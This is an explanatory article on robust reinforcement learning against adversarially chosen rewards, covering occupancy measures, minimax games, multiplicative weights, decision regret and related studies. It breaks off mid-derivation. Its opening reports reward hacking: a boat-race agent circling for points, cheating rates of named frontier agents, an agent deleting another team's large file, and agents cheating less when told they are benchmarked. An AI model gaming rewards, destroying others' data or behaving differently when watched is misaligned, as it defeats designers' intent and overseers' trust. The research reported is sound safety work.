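# Training agents against adversarially chosen rewards with no-regret learning

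## Wrong rewards, zero-sum games and regret

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. A designer writes the reward function, which assigns a number to what the agent does, or fits it to data such as human ratings. The agent optimizes that function even if it differs from what the designer intended. Training against adversarially chosen rewards is one response to the risk that the function is wrong. The designer specifies a set of reward functions that might be right, a second learner picks functions from the set under which the agent does badly, and the agent and second learner learn against each other over many rounds. The theory comes from the older subjects of zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, and online learning, the study of repeated decisions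 against an unpredictable opponent.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Clark and Amodei, 2016) describes the best-known case of a wrong reward, an agent that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Human players understand the goal as finishing quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route. OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect progress in the race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players. The learning algorithm had worked, but the score was a poor proxy for winning the race.

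Language models are also trained on proxy rewards. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual sources: a model fitted to human preferences, another AI acting as judge, or an automatic check such as a unit test. Each reduces a complicated aim to a simple score. Early in training, a higher score tends to mean better work, but strong optimization pushes the model towards outputs unlike those the evaluator learned from, where the score can rise while quality falls. Wang and colleagues call a reward misspecified when it fails to rank outputs in the same order as the true objective. But a proxy that preserves this order can still mislead an agent whose actions have random outcomes. Suppose three outcomes are truly worth 0, 0.9 and 1, and the proxy scores them 0, 0.1 and 1. The proxy favors a coin flip between the worst and best outcomes over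 a guarantee of the middle one, even though the coin flip is truly worth only 0.5 on average.

Current models differ widely in how often they cheat. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the AI safety company Gray Swan in December 2026, includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models and averages each model's cheating rate over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports higher rates on the same test for xAI's Grok 4.7 (50.9%) and Gemini 3.8 Flash (62.8%). In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of build files deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. The margins of error are wide. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, for example, scored 4.1%, with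 a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%.

A low cheating rate may also be partly an effect of the test itself. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior, and Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. The previous version's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The result comes from a single environment and a few days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative.

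Cheating rates do not show which reward led a model to cheat. An example in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) is better evidence of that link. OpenAI built a reward model to give its AI a "Nerdy" persona, and that reward model happened to score outputs higher when they mentioned goblins and similar creatures. The trained models learned to mention them more often, and their outputs were then used in training later models. Rogero finds mixed evidence on whether more capable models exploit their rewards more often, so there is little reason to expect the problem to disappear as models improve.

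### Return as an inner product

The standard model of the agent's task is a Markov decision process. It has a finite set of states $S$, a finite set of actions $A$, a probability distribution over starting states, and transition probabilities $P(s'\mid s,a)$, the chance of reaching state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. "Markov" means this chance depends only on the current state and action. A reward function $r$ gives each state-action pair a number $r(s,a)$, here between 0 and 1. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability $\pi(a\mid s)$ of each action in each state.

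Reward that arrives later counts for less. A discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, multiplies the reward at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, and the discounted return of a policy is

$$J(\pi,r)=(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

Many texts leave out the factor $(1-\gamma)$. It changes no comparison between policies, and it keeps the return between 0 and 1.

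The same discounting applies to visits. The occupancy measure of a policy is

$$d_\pi(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathbb{P}_\pi(s_t=s,\,a_t=a).$$

*The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes it as the relative frequency of visits to each state-action pair, discounted by how far in the future the visit lies. The entries are nonnegative and sum to one. To get from here to the return, write the expected reward at step $t$ as a sum over all pairs of the probability of being at that pair times its reward. Then exchange the sum over time with the sum over pairs, which is legitimate because the discounted series converges absolutely. What multiplies $r(s,a)$ is exactly $d_\pi(s,a)$:

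$$J(\pi,r)=\sum_{s,a} d_\pi(s,a)\,r(s,a)=\langle d_\pi,r\rangle.$$

*Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) gives this proof line by line for the version without $(1-\gamma)$. The policy and the environment determine $d_\pi$, the designer's aims determine $r$, and the identity combines them only through a product. So anyone who has estimated $d_\pi$ can score the policy under many candidate rewards without running it again.

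Occupancy measures also mix well. Let a mixed policy draw one policy at random from a list at the start of an episode and follow it throughout. Its occupancy measure is the weighted average of those on the list, and some ordinary policy has that same occupancy measure, because the set of occupancy measures is convex. *Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (2023) states this for episodes of fixed length, along with the formula that recovers a policy:

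$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{d(s,a)}{\sum_{a'}d(s,a')}.$$

The choice is arbitrary in states with no visits. For the discounted case, *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (2026) takes the two-way translation from Martin Puterman's textbook.

The averaging has to be done on the occupancy measures, because averaging action probabilities state by state can give a different result. Suppose one policy always enters a room and turns left there, while a second never enters the room but would turn right if it did. An equal mixture of the two enters half the time and then always turns left. A policy that averages the action probabilities also enters half the time, but turns left on only half of those visits.

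### Zero-sum games and the minimax theorem

Suppose the designer has two candidate rewards, $r_1$ and $r_2$, and cannot tell which is right. Policy A gets 1 under $r_1$ and 0 under $r_2$, while policy B gets 0 under $r_1$ and 1 under $r_2$. This can happen in a process with one state and two actions, where A always takes the first action, B always takes the second, $r_1$ rewards only the first action, and $r_2$ rewards only the second.

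| | $r_1$ | $r_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 1 | 0 |
| Policy B | 0 | 1 |

This table is a zero-sum game. The policy player picks a row to make the payoff large, and the reward player picks a column to make it small. If the policy player commits first, the reward player picks the column where that row has a 0, so either policy guarantees a payoff of only 0. If the reward player commits first, the policy player gets 1.

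Randomizing removes the advantage. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's options. If the policy player chooses A with probability $p$, the expected payoff is $p$ under $r_1$ and $1-p$ under $r_2$. The worse of the two is largest at $p=1/2$, where both equal 1/2. The reward player, by mixing its columns equally, can hold every policy to 1/2, so neither side can improve on that figure. In 1928 John von Neumann proved that the same thing happens in every finite zero-sum game. With $M$ the table of payoffs and $p$ and $q$ the players' mixed strategies,

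$$\max_p\min_q\, p^\top M q\;=\;\min_q\max_p\, p^\top M q .$$

The left side is what the policy player can guarantee when it commits first, and the right side is what it gets when the reward player commits first. *Online Prediction in Sub-linear Space* (2022) states the result as a standard tool and adds that the value of the game, which both sides equal, is unique.

An equal mixture of A and B guarantees 1/2 in expectation. A mixed policy that tosses a coin once per episode earns 1 in some episodes and 0 in the others. In the one-state process, a policy that tosses a fresh coin at every step has the same occupancy measure and so the same expected return, but when $\gamma$ is close to 1, its discounted reward in a single episode is usually near 1/2. The two policies have the same value in the game, but a designer who wants to avoid occasional complete failures would prefer the second.

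The boat race gives a less symmetrical table. The two candidate rewards are the game score and finishing the race, with the agent's score from circling the lagoon scaled to 1. Human scores were lower by a factor of 1.2, so if human players stand in for a policy that finishes, finishing earns about 0.83 on the first reward and 1 on the second. Circling earns 1 and 0. Finishing every time therefore guarantees about 0.83, while circling every time guarantees 0. The optimal mixture still circles in one episode out of seven and guarantees about 0.86, because the game score is on the list of plausible rewards and so gets some weight. The fraction also depends on the scales of the two rewards, which the designer has to choose.

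For a full Markov decision process, let each row of the table be a deterministic policy, which fixes one action in every state, and each column a candidate reward. The payoff is the return $\langle d_\pi,r\rangle$. Even for a small problem, the table is far too large to write out, because 20 states with 4 actions each allow $4^{20}$ deterministic policies, about a trillion. The game is still manageable because the return is linear in both the occupancy measure and the reward, so any mixture of rows has a single occupancy measure, which here takes 80 numbers, and any mixture of columns amounts to a single averaged reward.

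### Regret and the multiplicative weights update

Von Neumann's theorem establishes that good mixed strategies exist. Online learning supplies a way to approach them by repeated play. In each of $T$ rounds a learner spreads probabilities $p_t$ over $N$ choices. It then observes a loss $\ell_t(i)$ between 0 and 1 for every choice $i$ and pays the average loss under its own probabilities. Its regret is the amount by which it did worse than the best single choice in hindsight:

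$$R_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\langle p_t,\ell_t\rangle-\min_{i}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t(i).$$

A learner has no regret if $R_T/T$ goes to zero as $T$ grows. Total regret may keep rising, as long as it rises more slowly than the number of rounds. The benchmark is modest, since a learner can have no regret and still do terribly if all its options are terrible. The definition's strength is that it assumes nothing about where the losses come from, so an opponent may choose them after studying the learner's method.

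The learner has to randomize its choices against such an opponent. Suppose it instead picked one of two choices in each round by a deterministic rule that the opponent knew. The opponent could assign loss 1 to that choice and 0 to the other every time. Over $T$ rounds, the learner would lose $T$ while the better fixed choice would lose at most $T/2$, so regret would grow in proportion to $T$.

The multiplicative weights update avoids this trap with very little machinery. Every choice starts with weight 1, and after each round the learner shrinks each weight according to the loss of that choice:

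$$w_{t+1}(i)=w_t(i)\,e^{-\eta\,\ell_t(i)},\qquad p_t(i)=\frac{w_t(i)}{\sum_j w_t(j)}.$$

The step size $\eta$ controls how sharply the learner adjusts. Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire proposed this form in 1997 and called it Hedge. Later work used it in the apprenticeship-learning game, in which an agent learns from an expert's demonstrations without being given the reward.

The proof that it works follows the total weight, $W_t=\sum_i w_t(i)$. The total starts at $N$, and at the end it is at least the weight of the best choice, $e^{-\eta L^*}$, where $L^*$ is that choice's total loss. So the logarithm of the total falls by at most $\eta L^*+\ln N$ over the whole run. In each round, meanwhile, it falls by at least $\eta\langle p_t,\ell_t\rangle-\eta^2/8$, by a standard inequality for bounded random variables (Hoeffding's lemma). Adding up the rounds and rearranging gives

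$$R_T\le\frac{\ln N}{\eta}+\frac{\eta T}{8}.$$

A small $\eta$ makes the first term large because the learner is slow to drop bad choices, and a large $\eta$ makes the second large because the learner overreacts to single rounds. The best compromise is $\eta=\sqrt{8\ln N/T}$. *Periodicity in Hedge-myopic system and an asymmetric NE-solving paradigm* (2024) states that this value keeps regret to at most $\sqrt{(T/2)\ln N}$. A learner that samples one choice per round and incurs that choice's loss does nearly as well. *Online Prediction in Sub-linear Space* gives a regret bound for this learner with an extra term of order $\sqrt{T\log(N/\delta)}$, where $\delta$ is the probability that the bound fails.

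When the reward player runs the update, the $N$ choices are the candidate rewards, and the loss of a candidate is the return that the current policy earns under it. With 2 candidates and 1,000 rounds, the bound is 18.6, or less than 0.02 per round. With a million candidates, it is 83, or 0.08 per round. The bound grows slowly because it depends on $N$ only through the logarithm. Computation grows much faster, since the learner still has to update a million weights in every round.

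In the two-policy game, the update quickly lowers the reward of a policy player that never changes its policy. Suppose this player chooses A in all 1,000 rounds. The reward player starts with equal weights on $r_1$ and $r_2$. Its loss is always 1 under $r_1$ and 0 under $r_2$, so it shifts towards $r_2$, which has about 98% of the probability after 50 rounds. The policy player collects about 9.6 in total, or under 0.01 per round, which is close to the 0 that policy A guarantees. Alternating between A and B would have given it close to the 1/2 per round that the equal mixture guarantees.

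Freund and Schapire extended the analysis to games in 1999. *Multiplicative weights, equalizers, and P=PPAD* (2016) recounts their proof that a player who uses multiplicative weights reaches the value of a zero-sum game against any opponent, which also gave a new proof of von Neumann's theorem. The result applies to payoffs averaged over the rounds, but the strategies themselves need not converge. In games such as rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium can repel them, so play keeps cycling.

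## What the adversary may choose and what counts as doing well

Before multiplicative weights can approach the value of a zero-sum game, the designer has to define the game by choosing which rewards the adversary may pick and what payoff the two players compete over. Changing only the payoff can change which policy is optimal.

### The game over occupancy measures

The reward class $\mathcal R$ is the set of rewards open to the reward player. It can be a short list or a continuous region. *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* (2012), for example, uses every reward that satisfies a system of linear inequalities, which makes the class a polytope, a bounded region with flat sides. Eysenbach and Levine (2019), in *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?*, define the game between a "policy player" and a "reward player" for episodes of fixed length. Its discounted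 form is

$$\max_{d\in\mathcal D}\;\min_{r\in\mathcal R}\;\langle d,r\rangle,$$

where $\mathcal D$ contains every occupancy measure that some policy can produce. A table of nonnegative numbers $d(s,a)$ belongs to $\mathcal D$ exactly when it balances at every state:

$$\sum_a d(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\,\mu(s)+\gamma\sum_{s',a'}P(s\mid s',a')\,d(s',a').$$

Here $\mu(s)$ is the probability of starting in $s$. The left side is the discounted frequency of visits to $s$, and the right side adds up the visits that begin there and those that arrive from an earlier state.

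These conditions and the return are both linear in $d$. When the adversary chooses from a list of $N$ candidate rewards, the game is therefore a linear program, a standard problem with fast solvers. The goal is to find the largest $v$ for which some $d$ in $\mathcal D$ satisfies $\langle d,r_i\rangle\ge v$ for every $i$. Normalizing the solution $d$ state by state gives a policy.

Now suppose that $\mathcal R$ is convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its members, and that it is also bounded and includes its boundary. Then the order of moves does not matter:

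$$\max_{d\in\mathcal D}\min_{r\in\mathcal R}\langle d,r\rangle=\min_{r\in\mathcal R}\max_{d\in\mathcal D}\langle d,r\rangle.$$

Averaging rewards takes the place of randomizing in von Neumann's theorem. Without convexity, the equality can fail. In the earlier game where A earns 1 only under $r_1$ and B earns 1 only under $r_2$, a reward player that must commit to one of the two rewards lets the policy player earn 1, while the policy player can guarantee only 1/2. Adding all averages of $r_1$ and $r_2$ to the class lets the reward player hold the policy player to 1/2. The policy player's guarantee doesn't fall, because a linear function on a set of averages is smallest at one of the original points.

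Let $v$ be the value of the game and $d^*$ an optimal choice for the policy player. Then $d^*$ earns at least $v$ under every reward in the class. This guarantee is useful to the designer only if three premises hold.

The guarantee requires the true reward to be in the class or close to it. If the true reward differs from some member by at most 0.05 in every state-action pair, the optimal policy still earns at least $v-0.05$, because the entries of $d^*$ sum to one. If the boat-race designer lists several ways of weighting the targets but leaves out finishing the race, the optimal policy may still circle the lagoon. A larger class makes such omissions less likely but lowers the value. If the class contains every reward within fixed bounds, the adversary can assign the minimum reward everywhere, so every policy has the same worst case.

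The dynamics have to stay fixed while the reward player chooses. An adversary that can also change the transition probabilities changes $\mathcal D$, so the argument from linearity no longer applies. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2020), in *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, study this harder problem, where both costs and transitions are uncertain. Their dynamic programming method is exact when the uncertainties are independent. For coupled uncertainties, they trade solution quality against computation.

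Finally, the policy player has to optimize well. If training stops at a policy whose worst-case return is 0.1 below $v$, the guarantee falls by 0.1. The designer cannot measure this shortfall from the training curve, because the curve records return against the rewards the adversary found, which overstates the worst-case return when the adversary is weak.

### Return, improvement and decision regret

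Worst-case return compares raw scores across different rewards, and those scores may not be comparable. Two other payoffs compare policies under the same reward. One is the improvement over a baseline policy with occupancy measure $d_0$:

$$\max_{d\in\mathcal D}\min_{r\in\mathcal R}\langle d-d_0,r\rangle.$$

The apprenticeship-learning game uses this payoff, with the expert as the baseline. The game's value is never negative, because the policy player can copy the expert.

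The other is decision regret, the gap between a policy's return and the best return that any policy could get under that reward. The policy player minimizes its largest value:

$$\min_{d\in\mathcal D}\max_{r\in\mathcal R}\Big(\max_{g\in\mathcal D}\langle g,r\rangle-\langle d,r\rangle\Big).$$

Unlike an online learner's regret, decision regret concerns one policy and one reward, and no learning has to take place.

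A small example separates the payoffs. The scores now go beyond the range from 0 to 1 to keep the arithmetic simple.

| | $r_1$ | $r_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 10 | 0 |
| Policy B | 4 | 1 |

Let $p$ be the probability of choosing A. The expected return is $4+6p$ under $r_1$ and $1-p$ under $r_2$. The return under $r_2$ is always smaller, and it is largest at $p=0$. An agent that maximizes worst-case return therefore always chooses B. This guarantees a return of 1, but compared with always choosing A, it gives up 6 points under $r_1$ to gain 1 point under $r_2$.

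Minimizing the worst-case decision regret balances those losses. Under $r_1$ the best policy earns 10, so the regret is $10-(4+6p)=6(1-p)$. Under $r_2$ the best policy earns 1, so the regret is $1-(1-p)=p$. The larger regret is minimized when the two are equal, at $p=6/7$. The policy player therefore chooses A with probability 6/7, and its expected regret is 6/7 under either reward.

Adding 100 to both entries in the $r_2$ column leaves B better than A by one point under $r_2$. But $r_1$ now gives the lower return for every policy, so maximizing worst-case return now means always choosing A instead of always choosing B. Minimizing decision regret still means choosing A with probability 6/7, because the 100 is added to both the best return and the policy's own return and cancels.

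| Payoff | Original rewards | After adding 100 to $r_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case return | B always, guarantees 1 | A always, guarantees 10 |
| Worst-case improvement over B | B always, guarantees 0 | B always, guarantees 0 |
| Worst-case decision regret | A with probability 6/7, at most 6/7 | A with probability 6/7, at most 6/7 |

Improvement over a baseline is also unaffected by the added constant, but in this example the policy player has no reason to move from B, because any shift towards A lowers the payoff under $r_2$. The payoff becomes useful when some policy beats the baseline under every reward. If a third policy C earned 6 under $r_1$ and 2 under $r_2$, the policy player would choose it and guarantee an improvement of 1.

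Which payoff is appropriate depends on what the numbers mean. If both rewards count the same thing, such as lives saved, then a return of 0 under $r_2$ is a disaster, and worst-case return is right to avoid it. If the two columns come from separately fitted reward models, their zero points are arbitrary and only differences within a column are meaningful. Decision regret still requires the sizes of those differences to be comparable, since multiplying $r_2$ by 6 changes the regret-minimizing choice from $p=6/7$ to $p=1/2$. The two criteria agree whenever the best achievable return is the same under every candidate reward. In the scaled boat race it is 1 under both rewards, so minimizing regret and maximizing worst-case return both lead to circling in one episode out of seven.

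Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, make the general case for regret, which penalizes a policy under a reward only if another policy would do better under that reward. But using regret makes the computation harder. The best return under $r$ is a maximum of linear functions, so decision regret is convex in $r$ instead of linear, and randomizing over rewards is no longer the same as averaging them. In the earlier game, A earns 1 only under $r_1$ and B earns 1 only under $r_2$. If a coin flip picks the reward, every policy has an expected regret of 1/2. Under the average of the two rewards, every policy earns 1/2 and has no regret. The minimax equality holds only if the reward player may randomize.

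For a finite list of rewards, the extra computation is one ordinary planning problem per candidate, to find its best return. Continuous classes are harder. The largest regret over a polytope always occurs at a corner, but if each of 50 reward values has its own range, the polytope has $2^{50}$ corners, about a quadrillion. Regan and Boutilier avoid listing them. They solve the problem for a few rewards, search for the reward under which the resulting policy has the most regret, add it to the set, and repeat until the search finds no reward with higher regret. The search takes a lot of computation, so they also tested a faster approximation, which changed the minimax regret by well under 10% on average.

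Regan and Boutilier's experiments used 20 random processes with ten states and five actions, and the program started with only a range for each of the 50 reward values. It narrowed these ranges through yes-or-no questions about whether a particular value exceeded a threshold. When it chose policies by minimax regret and selected questions about the state-action pairs that mattered most to its current solution, it found a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 questions on average. The ranges still had 67.8% of their original total width, so most of the uncertainty did not affect the choice of policy. Policies chosen by worst-case return did much worse under the true reward. After the first few questions, the regret-based program even achieved the higher worst-case return, which Regan and Boutilier attribute to its better choice of questions.

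Designers can also use minimax regret when they are unsure which class of rewards the adversary may choose from. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) limits the adversary to rewards with a given correlation to a proxy, and proposes minimax regret for designers who are unsure of that correlation.

### Reward differences that never change behavior

The added 100 is a special case of potential-based reward shaping. Choose any function $\Phi$ that gives each state a number, its potential, and add to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ the amount

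$$F(s,a,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

Over an episode, the potential gained on entering a state cancels against the potential subtracted on leaving it. Only the first term remains:

$$(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big)=-(1-\gamma)\,\Phi(s_0).$$

The starting state does not depend on the policy, so shaping shifts every policy's return by the same amount and never changes how the policies rank. In a process with one state, shaping can only add a constant to all rewards. For example, a potential of $-100/(1-\gamma)$ adds 100.

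This matters for reward classes that contain every reward within some distance of a base reward, because the adversary can use part of that distance for shaping. If the potential at the start is positive, shaping lowers every policy's return by the same amount. The policy player's payoff looks worse, but the player has no reason to act differently. The shift cancels out in both decision regret and improvement over a baseline.

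In *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Summa and colleagues (2026) keep worst-case return and remove the redundancy from the reward class instead. They group rewards that differ only by shaping, keep one representative of each group, and prove that the smaller class gives every policy the same worst-case return as the original. The proof relies on the convention that the potential is zero at the start, so that shaping leaves returns exactly unchanged. Adding 100 to $r_2$ violates this convention, so replacing the resulting reward with its representative would change the worst-case return and could change the recommended policy.

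Under the convention, an adversary with exact gradients would never move in a shaping direction, because doing so doesn't change the payoff. Real adversaries estimate gradients from a limited number of episodes, and Liu and colleagues argue that the resulting noise makes them drift in shaping directions, which wastes updates and can make training settle too early. They tested this in a small grid world where an agent had to cross from one corner to the opposite one, and the adversary could choose any reward within a fixed Euclidean distance of the base reward. In the standard version, a substantial part of the adversary's updates went into shaping directions throughout training. Removing the redundancy cut that part to nearly zero, and the policy ended with a clearly higher worst-case return.

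The larger experiments test the idea less directly. Searching over representatives at every step would take too much computation, so Liu and colleagues trained a neural network to find the potential for the base reward alone and replaced the explicit adversary with a regularization term. They compared this method with ordinary regularized training on five simulated locomotion and reaching tasks, two Atari games and a robotic hand that manipulates a pen. Their method had a higher average return on all eight tasks with both regularizers, with gains from 9.2% on a simulated humanoid to 107.7% on a running robot called HalfCheetah. But these returns were calculated under the original reward, so they measure ordinary performance, and the gains may come partly from easier optimization.

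Liu and colleagues also ran a test closer to the question, in which they added random shifts to the training rewards that could reward walking backwards, then scored the policies on the original reward. On the two-legged Walker2d task with a shift of size 3, the standard method scored −260 and the new one −188. As they restored the removed shaping term in steps, the score fell steadily towards −260. This supports the claim that the shaping term itself did harm, although both policies failed at a task where unperturbed training scores about 3,000. Adding a random shaping term gave a score of −226, with a confidence interval that overlapped both results. The convergence proof also assumes that the loss for the potential is strongly convex, which is not true for neural networks.

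### When the adversary picks environments

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of decision regret as a training objective against unintended behavior, though it addresses a related problem. The adversary picks environments, and the reward is assumed to be correct. The results therefore don't show protection against a wrong reward, but they do show how the choice of payoff affects training.

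Goal misgeneralization occurs when a policy stays competent in a new situation but pursues a goal the designer did not intend. It can happen even with a correct reward, if another goal, the proxy, would have led to the same behavior in nearly all of training. A mouse that always found cheese in the top-left corner of a maze may have learned to go to the corner rather than to the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call each maze layout a level. A level is distinguishing if some policy optimal for the proxy goal falls more than $C$ short of the best return for the true goal. In a non-distinguishing level, every policy optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal.

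Suppose distinguishing levels make up a share $\alpha$ of training and a larger share $\beta$ of deployment, and returns lie between 0 and 1. Training is imperfect, so it finds some policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best average return. By the first theorem, if $\alpha\le\varepsilon$, one such policy pursues the proxy goal everywhere and falls more than $\beta C$ short of the best average return in deployment. This policy is within $\varepsilon$ of the best in training because it loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on the others, so its average loss is at most $\alpha$. With $\alpha=\varepsilon=0.01$, $\beta=1$ and $C=0.9$, it loses at most 0.01 in training and more than 0.9 in deployment. The theorem shows that training can find such a policy, but not how often it does.

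In the second theorem, an adversary chooses the distribution of levels to maximize decision regret. Any policy whose worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum is within $\varepsilon$ of the best return on every deployment distribution over the same levels. This holds because the policy can see which level it is in, so some policy is optimal on every level and the minimum worst-case regret is zero. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of that minimum therefore has regret at most $\varepsilon$ on every level. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse, that a policy within $\varepsilon$ of optimal on every distribution must nearly minimize worst-case regret. If the adversary falls short of maximizing regret, the bound worsens in proportion to the shortfall.

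They tested the theory in three grid worlds and varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%. The standard method, domain randomization, draws levels from a fixed distribution. It needed the following shares to learn the true goal:

| Environment | True goal | Proxy goal | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | reach the cheese | reach the top-left corner | about 10% |
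| Cheese on a Dish | reach the cheese | reach the dish | about 1% |
| Keys and Chests | open chests | collect keys as well | about 10% |

Two other methods approximated the adversary by keeping a store of levels with high estimated regret. Robust prioritized level replay fills the store only with levels drawn from the training distribution. ACCEL also edits stored levels to make similar ones. Both learned the true goal at shares where domain randomization failed. In Cheese in the Corner, all versions succeeded at a share of 1%, and some succeeded at lower shares. At the lowest shares in Cheese on a Dish, domain randomization still did worse after 1.5 billion training steps than most regret-based versions did after 200 million.

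The results depended heavily on the estimate of regret. Calculating decision regret requires the best achievable return in a level, which a learning program does not normally know. The practical estimator used the highest return the agent had ever obtained in that level. An idealized estimator computed the true maximum, which in Keys and Chests meant checking 21,600 possible orders of collecting the objects. With the idealized estimator, ACCEL resisted misgeneralization in all three environments at every nonzero share tested. In Keys and Chests, ACCEL did worse than domain randomization when it used the practical estimator. The agent rarely reached a high return by chance in the distinguishing levels, so the estimator understated their regret and the adversary concentrated on the wrong levels.

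Every regret-based method that relied on the practical estimator failed when distinguishing levels were rare enough, because the adversary cannot store levels it never encounters. Letting ACCEL move the cheese freely solved this even when training started with no distinguishing levels, but someone has to know which edits to allow. Some policies also still ignored the cheese at certain positions in the maze.

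The same experiments show why worst-case return is a poor payoff here. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues had the adversary minimize return in Cheese in the Corner, it filled about 80% of its store with mazes where walls cut the mouse off from the cheese. Such mazes made up around 18% of the ordinary levels. The agent got no useful signal from them and failed even on ordinary levels. Like $r_2$ in the table of A and B, these mazes allow no policy to score well, so they dominate the worst case whatever the agent does.

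The second theorem does not hold in its simple form when the reward is hidden. Abdel Sadek and colleagues extend it to policies that cannot see the whole level, and a candidate reward can be treated as a hidden part of the level. No single policy is then optimal everywhere, and the minimum worst-case regret may be positive. The bound grows from $\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon$ plus the difference between that minimum and the lowest regret achievable on the deployment distribution. In the example with A and B, the minimum is 6/7. If deployment always uses $r_2$, always choosing B gives no regret, so the guarantee allows a shortfall of 6/7 on a task where the best return is 1.

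### When learning stagnates

When minimum regret is positive, an adversary that maximizes regret can also stop showing the agent environments it could still learn from. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) describes two T-shaped mazes that look identical to the agent, with the goal on the left in one and on the right in the other. Reaching the goal earns 1 and reaching the wrong end earns −1. The agent can only guess, which earns 0 on average, so its regret stays at 1.0 however long it trains. The adversary can also choose ordinary mazes, where success earns 0.9 and failure earns 0, so regret is at most 0.9. It therefore ends up choosing only the T-mazes, each half the time. An agent that guesses evenly in the T-mazes can still meet the minimax regret criterion while failing every ordinary maze, even though another policy could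 do equally well in the T-mazes and solve all the ordinary ones.

Beukman and colleagues call this regret stagnation. They address it by solving a sequence of games. After the first game, they fix the policy's behavior for every sequence of observations and actions that can occur in the levels the adversary used. They then remove those levels from the adversary's options and solve the game again, letting the policy change only where it has not been fixed. They repeat this until the adversary has used every level. They prove that the final policy still minimizes worst-case regret over all levels, that each new game cannot raise the worst-case regret on the remaining levels, and that regret on earlier levels stays the same.

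The ReMiDi algorithm runs a few rounds of this procedure. In one test, the agent had to pull the correct one of 64 levers, and the adversary decided whether to reveal the answer. The correct lever earned 1 and a wrong one −1, or 10 and −10 when the answer was hidden. Random guessing has an expected regret of about 19.7 when the answer is hidden, but regret is at most 2 when it is visible, so standard regret-based training used hidden answers almost exclusively. Both methods found the hidden lever about 1 time in 64. When the answer was visible, ReMiDi always pulled the correct lever, while the standard method failed. In a test on simulated robots that could also be given an unguessable task, ReMiDi scored 257 on a four-legged robot called Ant, and the standard method scored −50.

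Beukman and colleagues designed these tests to produce stagnation, and note that stagnation has not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks. Their theory also requires each game to reach equilibrium and the program to know which sequences of events can occur in each level.

The remedy does not carry over to a reward the agent never observes. Suppose an episode starts in one of two rooms with equal probability. In the first room, $r_1$ gives 1 for turning left and $r_2$ gives 1 for turning right. In the second room, only $r_3$ gives any reward, which is 0.4 for pressing a green button instead of a red one. The best policy turns left half the time, with regret 0.25 under both $r_1$ and $r_2$. Always pressing the red button has a regret of only 0.2 under $r_3$, so the adversary ignores $r_3$ and the agent may never learn to press green. Pressing green would not reduce the agent's return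 under the other rewards. But the agent visits the second room whichever reward is true, so the first game already fixes its behavior there and the later games cannot improve it. A rule that breaks ties among minimax regret policies by their next-largest regret would help, whether or not the agent can tell which reward is true. Beukman and colleagues mention such a rule as future work.

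## How low regret becomes a robustness guarantee

An optimal choice $d^*$ for the policy player guarantees a payoff of at least the game value $v$ under every reward in the class. Training instead produces a sequence of policies, any one of which may do badly under some reward. But if both players learn with low regret, the equal mixture of all these policies, called the average iterate, has a worst-case payoff close to $v$.

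### The central inequality

In each of $T$ rounds, the policy player picks an occupancy measure $d_t$ from $\mathcal D$, the reward player picks a reward $r_t$ from $\mathcal R$, and the payoff is $\langle d_t,r_t\rangle$. Let $\bar d$ and $\bar r$ be the averages of the $d_t$ and the $r_t$. The policy player's regret compares its payoffs with those of the best fixed policy, and the reward player's regret compares them with those under the most damaging fixed reward:

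$$R^{\text{pol}}_T=\max_{d\in\mathcal D}\sum_{t=1}^T\langle d,r_t\rangle-\sum_{t=1}^T\langle d_t,r_t\rangle,\qquad R^{\text{rew}}_T=\sum_{t=1}^T\langle d_t,r_t\rangle-\min_{r\in\mathcal R}\sum_{t=1}^T\langle d_t,r\rangle.$$

When we add the two, the payoffs from actual play cancel. What remains is

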